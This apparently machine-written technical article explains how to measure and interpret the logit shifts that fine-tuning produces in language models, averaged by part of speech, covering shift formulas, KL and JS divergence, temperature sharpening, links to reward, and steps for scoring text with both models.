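# Logit shifts by part of speech: measuring what fine-tuning changes in a language model

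## Background: fine-tuning, logits and parts of speech

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model. It can turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, or make a chat assistant better at solving mathematics problems. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word, and a logit shift is the change that fine-tuning makes in that score. To measure it, a researcher runs the versions from before and after fine-tuning on the same text and subtracts the earlier scores from the later ones. If every word in the text is labelled with its part of speech, such as noun or article, the researcher can average the differences by label to see which kinds of word the two versions score most differently. No single paper introduced the method, and studies differ in what they subtract and how they group the words.

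### Tokens, logits and softmax

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers usually build that list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large sample of text, then repeats this step tens of thousands of times. The resulting vocabularies hold roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that most English words become one token each, usually with the preceding space included. Rarer words often take several tokens, as do many words in other languages. In their example, 14 English words from a recipe sentence take one token each, while the 16 words of the Spanish version take 33 tokens. This matters later because models score tokens, whereas grammatical labels apply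 to whole words.

Given the tokens so far (the prefix, or context), the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. They may be negative, and they have no fixed total. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

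Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The first two columns of numbers below are theirs. The last two are invented, and suppose that fine-tuning has added 1 to the logit of "the" and left the other logits unchanged.

| Next word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
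| all | 1.2 | .44 | 1.2 | .28 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | 1.9 | .57 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | 0.1 | .09 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | −0.5 | .05 |

Only one logit changed, but all four probabilities did, because any probability "the" gains must come from the other words. Conversely, adding 1 to all four logits leaves every probability unchanged. A difference in logits and a difference in probabilities are therefore separate quantities, and the choice of formula affects what a study can find.

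To write text, a program picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the toy model would write "all" before the fine-tuning and "the" after it. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. To score an existing text, the researcher instead gives the model the text's own preceding words at each position, even if the model would have written different ones, and reads off the score of the word that comes next in the text. Two models scoring the same document therefore receive identical prefixes at every position.

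### Kinds of fine-tuning

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A model with only this training is good at continuing documents but poor at doing what someone asks. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes such a model as treating an instruction as text to complete. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which a model prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity.

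Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token objective, but on instructions paired with example answers. At each position in an answer, training raises the probability of the token in the example, so the model learns to imitate the answers. Some developers apply the same objective to plain text from one field, such as medical records or scientific papers, to adapt a model to that field.

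Preference tuning trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, one pair for the prompt "What is malaria?" contains a short description of the disease and the reply "I don't know what malaria is." In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then adjust the language model so that answers with high predicted scores become more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly from the pairs, without a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that preference tuning is good for shaping a model's taste but poor for improving its correctness, and that developers of reasoning models often skip it.

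Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check in place of human preferences. The model writes its own answers, a program tests them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026), the program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, and there is a penalty for answers that run too long. The check applies to the answer as a whole and doesn't identify which words contributed to its success, whereas SFT supplies a target for every token. RLVR needs a task with checkable answers, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) described it as still largely confined to formal settings. It also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. In *What Broke & Why*, a model without prior SFT wrote malformed search queries and failed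 the format check on every attempt, so it got no useful signal from the reward.

Developers often run these stages one after another, so "before" could refer to several versions of the model. Textbooks tend to use "base model" for a model fresh from pretraining, but in a before-and-after comparison it means the model as it was just before the training under study, even if it had already been tuned. To measure the effect of preference tuning alone, for example, researchers should use the model that SFT produced as the base model. Such comparisons require the intermediate versions. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents the release of weights from every training stage of Instella-MoE, an openly available model, which lets outsiders isolate the effect of each stage.

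### Parts of speech

A part of speech is a class of words that behave alike in grammar. A Greek sketch of about 100 BC, traditionally credited to Dionysius Thrax, listed eight, and European grammars kept close to that list for two thousand years. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a word's class is determined by its relation to neighbouring words and the endings it takes. Meaning is only a loose guide. "Book" is a verb in "book that flight" and a noun in "hand me that book". The label therefore depends on the sentence, and tagging programs, which have to infer it from context, make some mistakes.

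Much current research uses the part-of-speech tags of Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts in many languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) lists 17 tags. Annotators may leave some tags unused in a given language but may not add new ones. They record finer distinctions, such as tense or number, in a separate layer of features. The project's page *Universal POS tags* sorts the tags into open classes, which readily take in new words, closed classes, which rarely do, and a third group for the rest.

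| Group | Tag | Kind of word | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | NOUN | common noun | cat, algorithm |
| Open | PROPN | proper noun | Colorado, IBM |
| Open | VERB | main verb | draw, go |
| Open | ADJ | adjective | red, young |
| Open | ADV | adverb | slowly, very |
| Open | INTJ | interjection | oh, hello |
| Closed | DET | determiner, including articles | the, a, this |
| Closed | ADP | preposition or postposition | in, under |
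| Closed | PRON | pronoun | she, who |
| Closed | AUX | auxiliary verb | can, should |
| Closed | CCONJ | coordinating conjunction | and, but |
| Closed | SCONJ | subordinating conjunction | because, whether |
| Closed | PART | particle | not, 's |
| Closed | NUM | numeral | two, 2026 |
| Other | PUNCT | punctuation | comma, full stop |
| Other | SYM | symbol | $, % |
| Other | X | anything else | asdf |

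Many studies use a coarser division into function words and content words. Function words, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions, serve a grammatical role. Content words are the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry most of the subject matter. This division nearly matches the one between closed and open classes. Numerals are an exception, because they form a closed class but "2026" is hardly a grammatical word. Punctuation fits neither category. Numerals and punctuation can make up a good part of the worked solution to a mathematics problem.

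There are few distinct function words, but they occur very often; "the" is the most common word in written English. A count of the tokens whose logits fine-tuning changed will therefore include many function words even if the training favoured no class. To interpret such a count, one has to know how common the class was to begin with.

### One sentence, two models

For example, a researcher might compare a general base model with a version fine-tuned on hospital notes, using the sentence "The nurse will check the dose." The researcher gives both models the prefix "The" and records the logit each assigns to "nurse", then gives both "The nurse" and records the logits for "will", and so on to the full stop. For each token, the researcher subtracts the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's and tags the token with its part of speech.

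| Token | Tag | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Logit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | NOUN | 6.1 | 7.0 | +0.9 |
| will | AUX | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 |
| check | VERB | 7.2 | 7.9 | +0.7 |
| the | DET | 11.0 | 10.9 | −0.1 |
| dose | NOUN | 5.8 | 8.1 | +2.3 |
| . | PUNCT | 10.2 | 10.3 | +0.1 |

The numbers are invented, but a real analysis also ends by averaging the shifts by label. The average shift is +1.6 for nouns, +0.7 for the verb, and −0.1 each for the auxiliary and the determiner. Grouped more coarsely, content words rose by 1.3 on average and function words hardly changed. "Dose" alone accounts for more than half of the content-word total, so an average over six tokens is not reliable.

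*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) reports a calculation of this type. The researchers sorted 280 frequent tokens by hand from text generated in a clinical writing task. For each category, they averaged the difference in log-probability between an older clinical model and its general counterpart. The result is not a part-of-speech table, because they used semantic categories and left out word fragments and ambiguous tokens.

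### What the comparison is for

A benchmark score shows how well a model does a task, but not which of its predictions fine-tuning changed. If a model's score on a mathematics test rises after fine-tuning, the model may be working through the problems better, or it may only be writing its answers in a form that the marking program accepts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of RLVR by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, argues that accuracy, reward and response length offer little insight into how the training changed the model. The team therefore ran the base and fine-tuned models on identical prefixes and compared their predictions token by token.

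The idea is older than RLVR. *LMDIFF* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) presented a tool that colours each token of a text according to which of two models gives it a higher probability. One trial used the abstract of a language-processing paper to compare GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a version fine-tuned on such papers. Technical terms like "BLEU" and "attention" were mostly more likely under the fine-tuned version, as expected, but the names of languages and the word "Transformer" were more likely under the original. Nearly all of these words are nouns or proper nouns, so an average over nouns would have mixed gains with losses. Strobelt and colleagues offered the tool as a source of hypotheses, which would then need statistical testing.

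A large shift on one kind of word does not necessarily mean that a capability has changed. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) examined the first token each model predicted. The pretrained model favoured words such as "the" and "a", and the fine-tuned models typically lowered these in favour of more relevant tokens. This shift need not mean that the models' command of articles changed, since they may simply have learned to begin with the answer.

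*Sparse but Critical* reports that "the" is among the most frequent words at positions where the base and fine-tuned models differ strongly, yet the two models mostly agree across all occurrences of the word. An average over determiners would therefore hide the few positions where they differ.

In *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models*, Mosbach reports experiments on how well a classifier could recover grammatical and other linguistic properties from the internal representations of BERT and two related models, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning appeared to add a good deal of linguistic information when the researchers represented each sentence by a single special token, but the gain became negligible when they averaged over all the tokens in the sentence. Mosbach concluded that there is no straightforward causal relationship between the linguistic information a model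 encodes and its performance on tasks.

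## What a logit shift measures, and which formula to use

The hospital-notes example used the simplest measure of a shift, the difference between two logits. It has a flaw that makes averages unreliable, and the alternatives can rank the same words differently. Below, $p(v)$ is the probability the base model gives token $v$ after some prefix, and $q(v)$ is the probability the fine-tuned model gives it after the same prefix. All logarithms are natural.

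### Measures for a single token

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, define the raw logit shift of a token as

$$\Delta_v = z_v^{\text{fine-tuned}} - z_v^{\text{base}}$$

Each position has a shift for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that the text doesn't contain. The two models need the same tokenizer so that $v$ stands for the same token in both.

The raw shift is flawed because adding a constant to every logit changes no probability. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) both give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because adding 3 multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^3$, and the factor cancels in the division. If the base model produces the first set and the fine-tuned model the second, every token has a raw shift of +3, yet the models behave identically. Training doesn't determine the constant, since its objectives depend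 only on the probabilities. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a free parameter in the logits.

The constant is the same for every token at a given position, so ranking tokens by raw shift within that position is valid. Kocher and colleagues rank tokens this way, listing those with the largest shifts at each position and counting how often each token makes the list. Averaging raw shifts across positions, as the hospital example did, is riskier. If the constant happens to be higher at positions where nouns come next, nouns will seem to have gained.

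A mean-centred logit shift removes the constant by subtracting the average shift over the vocabulary $V$:

$$\Delta_v - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u}\Delta_u$$

This average gives tokens that the model would never write the same weight as likely ones. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, ten of which are plausible next words, and fine-tuning lowers the logits of all the others by 2. The average shift is then about −2, so each plausible word has a centred shift of about +2, although its probability has hardly changed.

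The log-ratio, $\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, also equals the raw shift minus a constant for the position. Dividing one softmax formula by the other gives

$$\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = \Delta_v - \log\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\Delta_u}$$

The sum weights each token by its base probability, so the 99,990 implausible tokens barely affect it. The log-ratio doesn't account for how far a token's probability could have risen, which matters a good deal when comparing word classes.

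The change in log-odds takes account of that room. A token's odds are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, and the change is

$$\log\frac{q(v)}{1-q(v)} - \log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}$$

In the earlier toy example, fine-tuning added 1 to the logit of "the", one of four possible continuations of "So long and thanks for". The four measures give the following values.

| Next word | Raw logit shift | Mean-centred shift | Log-ratio | Change in log-odds |
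|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.70 |
| the | +1 | +0.75 | +0.55 | +1.00 |
| your | 0 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| that | 0 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.48 |

In each of the first three columns, the value for "the" is exactly 1 higher than the values for the other words. Within a position, these columns differ only by a constant, so they rank the words the same way. In the log-odds column, the other three words have different values. "All" falls the most because "the" made up a larger share of the probability on the words other than "all".

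### How the formula decides the ranking

The choice between log-ratio and log-odds has its largest effect when a comparison mixes predictable and unpredictable words. Consider two tokens at different positions in a text:

| | Predictable token | Unpredictable token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.04 |
| Odds | 49 to 1 → 99 to 1 | 1 to 49 → 1 to 24 |
| Change in log-odds | +0.70 | +0.71 |
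| Log-ratio | +0.010 | +0.693 |

The two gains are nearly equal in log-odds, but the second is almost seventy times the first in log-ratio. This happens because a probability cannot exceed 1, so a token's log-ratio cannot exceed $-\log p(v)$. That limit is 0.02 for a token that starts at probability 0.98 and 3.9 for one that starts at 0.02.

Grammar makes many function words so predictable that their probabilities have little room to rise. After "instead", the next word is very often "of", whereas a noun usually competes with many alternatives. An average log-ratio can therefore put nouns far above prepositions even if training pushed both equally hard. The ceiling limits only gains, so predictable words can still show large losses. If "of" fell from 0.98 to 0.02, its log-ratio would be −3.9.

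The log-ratios of a text's tokens add up to the change in the text's log-probability, so even small ones on frequent words can matter. If each token in a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.98, the model will write that exact solution 13% of the time. At 0.99 per token, this rises to 37%. Log-odds show more directly how far a token has moved against its competitors, but they don't add up in this way, and they exaggerate changes close to certainty. A token going from 0.9999 to 0.99999 gains 2.3 in log-odds.

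Researchers who compare word classes should ideally report both the log-ratio and the log-odds. If nouns show the largest shift by log-ratio but not by log-odds, the likely reason is that nouns were harder to predict before fine-tuning.

### Measures for a whole prediction

KL divergence combines the log-ratios of all possible next tokens into one number. It has two directions, depending on which model supplies the weights:

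$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training raises the probability of one from 0.001 to 0.2. That token's log-ratio is large, at 5.3. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ gives it a weight of 0.2 and comes to 0.88, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ gives it a weight of 0.001 and comes to 0.22. If training lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.001 instead, the two values would swap. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is therefore more sensitive to words that fine-tuning makes more likely, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ to words that it makes less likely, but neither shows which words changed.

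JS divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

JS divergence is 0.07 in both of the cases just described. *Sparse but Critical*, a paper from the Qwen team, gives three reasons for preferring it to KL divergence. It is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose. It cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so a few extreme positions don't dominate an average. And it stays finite on truncated distributions, which keep only the most probable tokens and set the rest to zero. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite if the fine-tuned model keeps a token that the base model's truncated distribution drops.

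Because JS divergence has an upper limit, when a token rises to near certainty its value is almost the same whether the token started at one in a thousand or one in a billion. JS divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word became more or less likely.

KL and JS divergence both compare probabilities across all the words a model could pick at a position, before it picks one. To tabulate them by word class, a researcher has to assign each position's divergence to the word that appears there, as the Qwen team did with the words its fine-tuned model sampled. But the probability of some other word may have changed more. For example, a position where "the" appears could have a high divergence because fine-tuning made a verb more likely there.

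Base rank is cruder because it records only where the fine-tuned model's chosen token ranks in the base model's ordering, not the distances between ranks. In the toy example, the fine-tuned model's greedy choice, "the", has a base rank of 2, so the position doesn't count as shifted under the third-place threshold, even though the greedy choice changed. A token's probability can also fall from 0.98 to 0.5 while its base rank stays at 1. The advantage of base rank is that it doesn't change with additive constants or with a general rise in confidence that keeps the tokens in the same order.

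### Exact and sampled KL divergence

At each position, both models output a complete distribution over the vocabulary, so a single sum gives either KL divergence exactly. The divergence between the models' complete answers is harder to compute because the number of possible answers is unlimited. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways to estimate it from samples.

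The simplest way to estimate the KL divergence is to sample answers from the fine-tuned model and average their log-ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy. In the toy example, the exact value of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.12. A single sampled word gives +0.55 if it is "the" and −0.45 otherwise, so 43% of single-word estimates are negative, even though KL divergence cannot be.

John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, popularised a correction that adds $\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - 1$ to each log-ratio. The added term averages to zero, and the corrected estimate is never negative. The correction works well in the toy example, where every sample now gives either 0.13 or 0.12, but it works badly when the fine-tuned model occasionally samples a word that the base model strongly preferred. For a token with a base probability of 0.5 and a fine-tuned probability of 0.001, the corrected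 value is about 493.

Amini and colleagues propose an estimate that still samples the answers but computes the exact next-token divergence at each position in them. They prove that it is right on average and that its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. They tried the methods on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. Their estimate was the most stable, and the alternatives did not meaningfully reduce variance.

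The exact calculation gives a number for each position rather than for each word, so it doesn't show how much a word class such as nouns gained. Measuring that requires the log-ratios of the nouns themselves, which are noisier.

The average log-ratio also depends on where the text comes from. Over words drawn from the fine-tuned model, it is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is positive whenever the models differ. Over words drawn from the base model, it is $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is then negative. In the toy example, the same change in one logit gives an average of +0.12 on the fine-tuned model's words and −0.12 on the base model's.

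Developers often apply SFT to the chosen answers before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues use this fact about log-ratios to explain why the probability of those answers then tends to fall during DPO, even though people preferred them. The SFT model already writes text much like the chosen answers, so the average log-ratio on them has to go below zero as the model changes. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the SFT stage, the decline disappeared. If every word class in a table has a negative average, that may likewise reflect where the text came from.

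### General sharpening

Fine-tuning can make a model more confident in all its predictions. Suppose the base model gives three tokens the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and fine-tuning squares these and rescales them to sum to 1, giving about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The first token gains probability and the other two lose it, even though the change wasn't specific to any token.

Squaring is one case of lowering the temperature, a number $T$ by which a program divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and so squares the probabilities, up to rescaling. If fine-tuning did nothing but change the temperature, each token's log-ratio would be

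$$\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = \left(\frac{1}{T}-1\right)\log p(v) - \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for all tokens at the position. Within each position, the more likely a token was before, the more it gains. A researcher who averaged by word class would probably find that predictable function words rose and unpredictable content words fell, and could mistake this for training that favoured grammar over subject matter.

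Such sharpening is common. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, by taking the exponential of the average entropy of a model's predictions. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the chat-tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than the pretrained ones. At the start of an answer, the difference could be tenfold, for example 12 versus 1.2.

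These figures probably overstate how much sharper the models would be on identical text, because each model was continuing its own answers and the chat-tuned ones also had a chat template. Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model towards opening words such as "Sure", after which even the pretrained model becomes more certain. When they gave pretrained models such openings, the branching factor fell.

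#### Fitting a temperature

To separate sharpening from changes to particular words, a researcher can fit one temperature to the base model and study what remains. If $p_T$ is the base model's distribution at temperature $T$, the fit is

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\sum_{x}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where the sum runs over the prefixes $x$ in the text. The adjusted shift of a token is then $\log\frac{q(v)}{p_{\hat T}(v)}$. Under pure sharpening this is zero for every token.

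The adjustment can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning favored a token. Suppose fine-tuning squares the three probabilities above and doubles the weight of the third token before rescaling, which gives about (0.77, 0.19, 0.04). The third token's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.04, a log-ratio of −0.85. If the fit over the whole text gives a temperature of 0.5, the adjusted shift is +0.67, because sharpening alone would have lowered the probability to 0.02.

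Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted a temperature in the other direction. To correct overconfidence in tuned models, they adjusted the tuned model's temperature to match the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Questions on which the two models had different top answers pushed the temperature too high. If the pretrained model gives the tuned model's top answer less probability than it would have if all options were equally likely, the best-fitting temperature for that question is infinite. Luo and colleagues therefore fitted the temperature only on questions where the models agreed.

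Disagreements distort the fit to the base model in a similar way. If the fine-tuned model's top token has a low probability under the base model, a higher temperature brings the base model closer to the fine-tuned one by flattening its distribution. A researcher can avoid this by fitting the temperature only on positions where both models have the same top token, then applying it everywhere.

Changing the temperature to any value above zero leaves the tokens in the same order, so adjusting for temperature can't remove changes that training makes to that order. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning with temperatures from 0.5 to 5. None of these temperatures gave the base models the combination of valid outputs and well-matched probabilities that fine-tuning did. At a temperature of 3, no more than 30% of any model's outputs were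 valid.

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, applied a temperature control to RLVR. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on mathematics problems, and its accuracy with sampled answers rose by 32.5 percentage points. They then raised the trained model's temperature until its average entropy was at least as high as before training, and the model kept 32.2 of the 32.5 points. Its accuracy with greedy decoding, which temperature does not affect, rose by 22.1 points. At least in this run, token-level sharpening explained almost none of the gain in accuracy. They did not examine word classes, where sharpening might still account for much of the pattern.

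#### Sharpening of whole answers

A model can also become more confident about whole answers, and a temperature fit does not remove this effect. Suppose a model starts its answer with word A or word B, each with probability 0.5. A has only one possible continuation, while B has four equally likely ones. Squaring the probabilities of the five complete answers and rescaling them raises A to 0.8, whereas doing the same to the probabilities of the first word alone would leave it at 0.5. A gains because its continuations are less varied than B's, even though the gain looks specific to that word.

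Lin and colleagues produced an example of this by rewarding the model for repeating the answer it had most often given before training, right or wrong. Average entropy fell by only 0.015 per token, yet the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts dropped 4.9 points below its level before training. The model had become fixed on its answers at a few branching points, and averaging over thousands of routine tokens diluted the effect. Ordinary RLVR behaved differently. On 121 problems where the original model sometimes found the right answer but most often gave a particular wrong one, RLVR cut the rate of that wrong answer from 28% to 11%, whereas sharpening of whole answers would have raised it.

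### What a log-ratio has to do with reward

For one kind of reinforcement learning, there is an exact formula for the log-ratio that ideal training would produce. The training maximises the average reward $r$ of the model's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $y$ is a complete answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model multiplies the base probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward:

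$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that $q^*$ uniquely maximizes the objective. Substituting the formula for $q^*$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when $q$ equals $q^*$. *Logit Grafting* derives a similar result for adding one model's logit shift to another model.

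For a complete answer, then, the log-ratio is the reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant. For a single token, one has to add up all the answers that begin with it. Let $W(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the base model might finish an answer from prefix $s$. Then

$$\log\frac{q^*(v\mid s)}{p(v\mid s)} = \log W(s,v) - \log W(s)$$

where $(s,v)$ is the prefix with token $v$ appended. The reward of the word itself appears nowhere in this formula. A token gains if the answers that follow it tend to do better than the answers available before the model chose it.

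Suppose a base model starts its solution to an algebra problem with "Let" 20% of the time and "The" 80% of the time. It solves the problem in 60% of attempts starting with "Let" and 20% of those starting with "The". A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Ideal training raises "Let" to 41% and lowers "The" to 59%, for log-ratios of +0.73 and −0.31. A table of word classes would show a gain for verbs and a loss for determiners, but the reward doesn't depend on word class. "Let" becomes more likely because setting up an equation more often leads to the right answer.

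Rafailov and colleagues derive the general version, which also allows for a reward on each token:

$$\beta\log\frac{q^*(v\mid s)}{p(v\mid s)} = r(s,v) + V(s,v) - V(s)$$

The value $V$ is $\beta\log W$ and measures the expected reward from that point on. The log-ratio depends only on the total on the right. If training gave a reward of 0.18 immediately for writing "Let" and adjusted the other rewards to match, the ideal fine-tuned model would be the same. A log-ratio therefore cannot show whether the training rewarded a word or something that came after it.

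The log-ratio can still sometimes point to the right words. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios identified the tokens of the false statements and stayed similar elsewhere, even though the training data had only ranked whole summaries. This was a single illustrative example, and they call for larger studies.

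*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) writes the same optimum as the base model's logits plus a term that depends on both the prefix and the candidate token. The paper analyses the effect of replacing that term with a fixed adjustment for each token, the same in every context. The loss in reward is small if the fixed adjustment is close to the ideal one at every prefix, but the bound on the loss grows with the square root of the answer's length. An average shift for a word or word class is a similar fixed adjustment, so it describes the training well only if the ideal shift varies little between contexts.

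Real training departs from these formulas. It usually stops before reaching the optimum, and a model cannot adjust each context separately, because the same weights produce all its predictions. Some RLVR runs, including those of Lin and colleagues, also use no KL penalty. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that part of the result can still hold when training stops early. Under an idealised training algorithm, the probability of each solution strategy is scaled by an exponential of its success rate times the training time, so more successful strategies gain on less successful ones throughout training.

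SFT trains a model to match example answers rather than to maximize a reward, so in the ideal case a token's log-ratio reflects how much more often the token appears in those answers than the base model predicted for the same context.

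## How to compute shifts by part of speech, and where errors enter

The calculation has seven steps: choose a text, score it with both models, match each prediction to the token it predicts, join tokens into words, tag the words, aggregate the shifts by tag, and test whether something other than word class explains the differences. Mistakes in most of these steps don't stop the program, and the resulting table can still look plausible.

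### Choose the text

A researcher can score text that the fine-tuned model wrote, text that the base model wrote, or reference text. As the previous section showed, the choice affects the sign of the average log-ratio. For text from any distribution $r$, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)$$

The expectation is therefore zero or positive on text sampled from the fine-tuned model, where $r$ equals $q$, and zero or negative on text sampled from the base model, where $r$ equals $p$. This assumes sampling at a temperature of 1 from the full distribution, because greedy decoding and truncated sampling produce text that follows neither $p$ nor $q$.

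Which model writes the text can have a large effect. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) studied whether a small "student" model picks up behavioural tendencies from a larger "teacher". In one experiment, the student wrote its own responses, and training pushed down the log-ratio between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. This log-ratio was positive on average because the student had written the text, so shorter responses had a lower total. With the first version of the training formula, the mean response length fell from 449 tokens to 6 within 125 steps.

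Strobelt and colleagues suggest using the same effect to identify which model wrote a text. They compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to replicate its output, on a passage that GPT-2 had written. GPT-2 gave almost every token a probability equal to or higher than DistilGPT-2 did.

Reference text that resembles pretraining data introduces its own bias, because a table made from it could show losses in nearly every word class. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, scored about 80 million words of such text, drawn from web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedia articles. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Perplexity per word was 9.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.9 for its chat-tuned version. For OLMo 2, an open model of the same size,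 it rose from 9.8 to 12.8 with preference tuning. These increases correspond to average log-ratios of −0.34 and −0.26 per word.

Comparing each class with the average over the whole text, instead of with zero, removes an offset that all classes share, but not one that varies between classes. Suppose that at some point in a clinical note, the base model gives "dose" a probability of 0.1 and "chart" 0.3, and fine-tuning swaps the two values. Nouns have a total probability of 0.4 before and after. The average log-ratio of these nouns is +0.55 on text from the fine-tuned model, where "dose" is the more common word, and −0.55 on text from the base model.

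Scoring text from both models gives lower and upper bounds on how much fine-tuning changes the probability of a whole class. If the class's total probability at some position changes from $P$ to $Q$, the average log-ratio of its words is at least $\log(Q/P)$ on the fine-tuned model's text and at most $\log(Q/P)$ on the base model's. Over complete documents these bounds are only approximate, because the two models' texts also contain different prefixes.

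The text must also be long enough to contain enough examples of the rarest class of interest. If interjections make up one word in a thousand, a researcher needs 100,000 words to observe about 100 of them.

### Score it with both models

Both models should receive exactly the same tokens. At each position, the researcher records the log-probability of the next token in the text, its base rank, the base model's entropy and the exact KL divergence. It is best to compute these during the run, because storing every logit for a million positions and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens takes about 300 gigabytes per model, even at two bytes per number.

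The Qwen team's *Sparse but Critical* computes most of its divergences on truncated distributions, with the same truncation used to generate the models' answers, but takes entropies and probabilities from estimates of the full distributions. Its main pattern, that few positions change much, also holds at other truncation levels and with the full distributions. A researcher who truncates should run a similar check, because truncation discards improbable words, and these may carry most of a small class's probability.

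Strobelt and colleagues treat two models as comparable only if they share a tokenizer and vocabulary and have special tokens in the same places. Ordinary fine-tuning usually preserves the tokenizer, but chat tuning often adds special tokens. When Tang and Yen scored one model's text with another model that had four extra tokens, they excluded the probability of those four, which was at most six in a million at any position.

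Chat templates, which mark where each speaker's turn begins, are harder to deal with. If only the fine-tuned model receives the template, the prefixes differ, and the measured shift combines the effects of training and the template. If both models receive it, the prefixes are identical, but the base model may not have been trained on that format. A researcher can run the comparison twice, once with the template for both models and once without it for either, and rely on the differences between parts of speech that appear both times. The averages should exclude the template's tokens and the user's prompt unless the study is about them.

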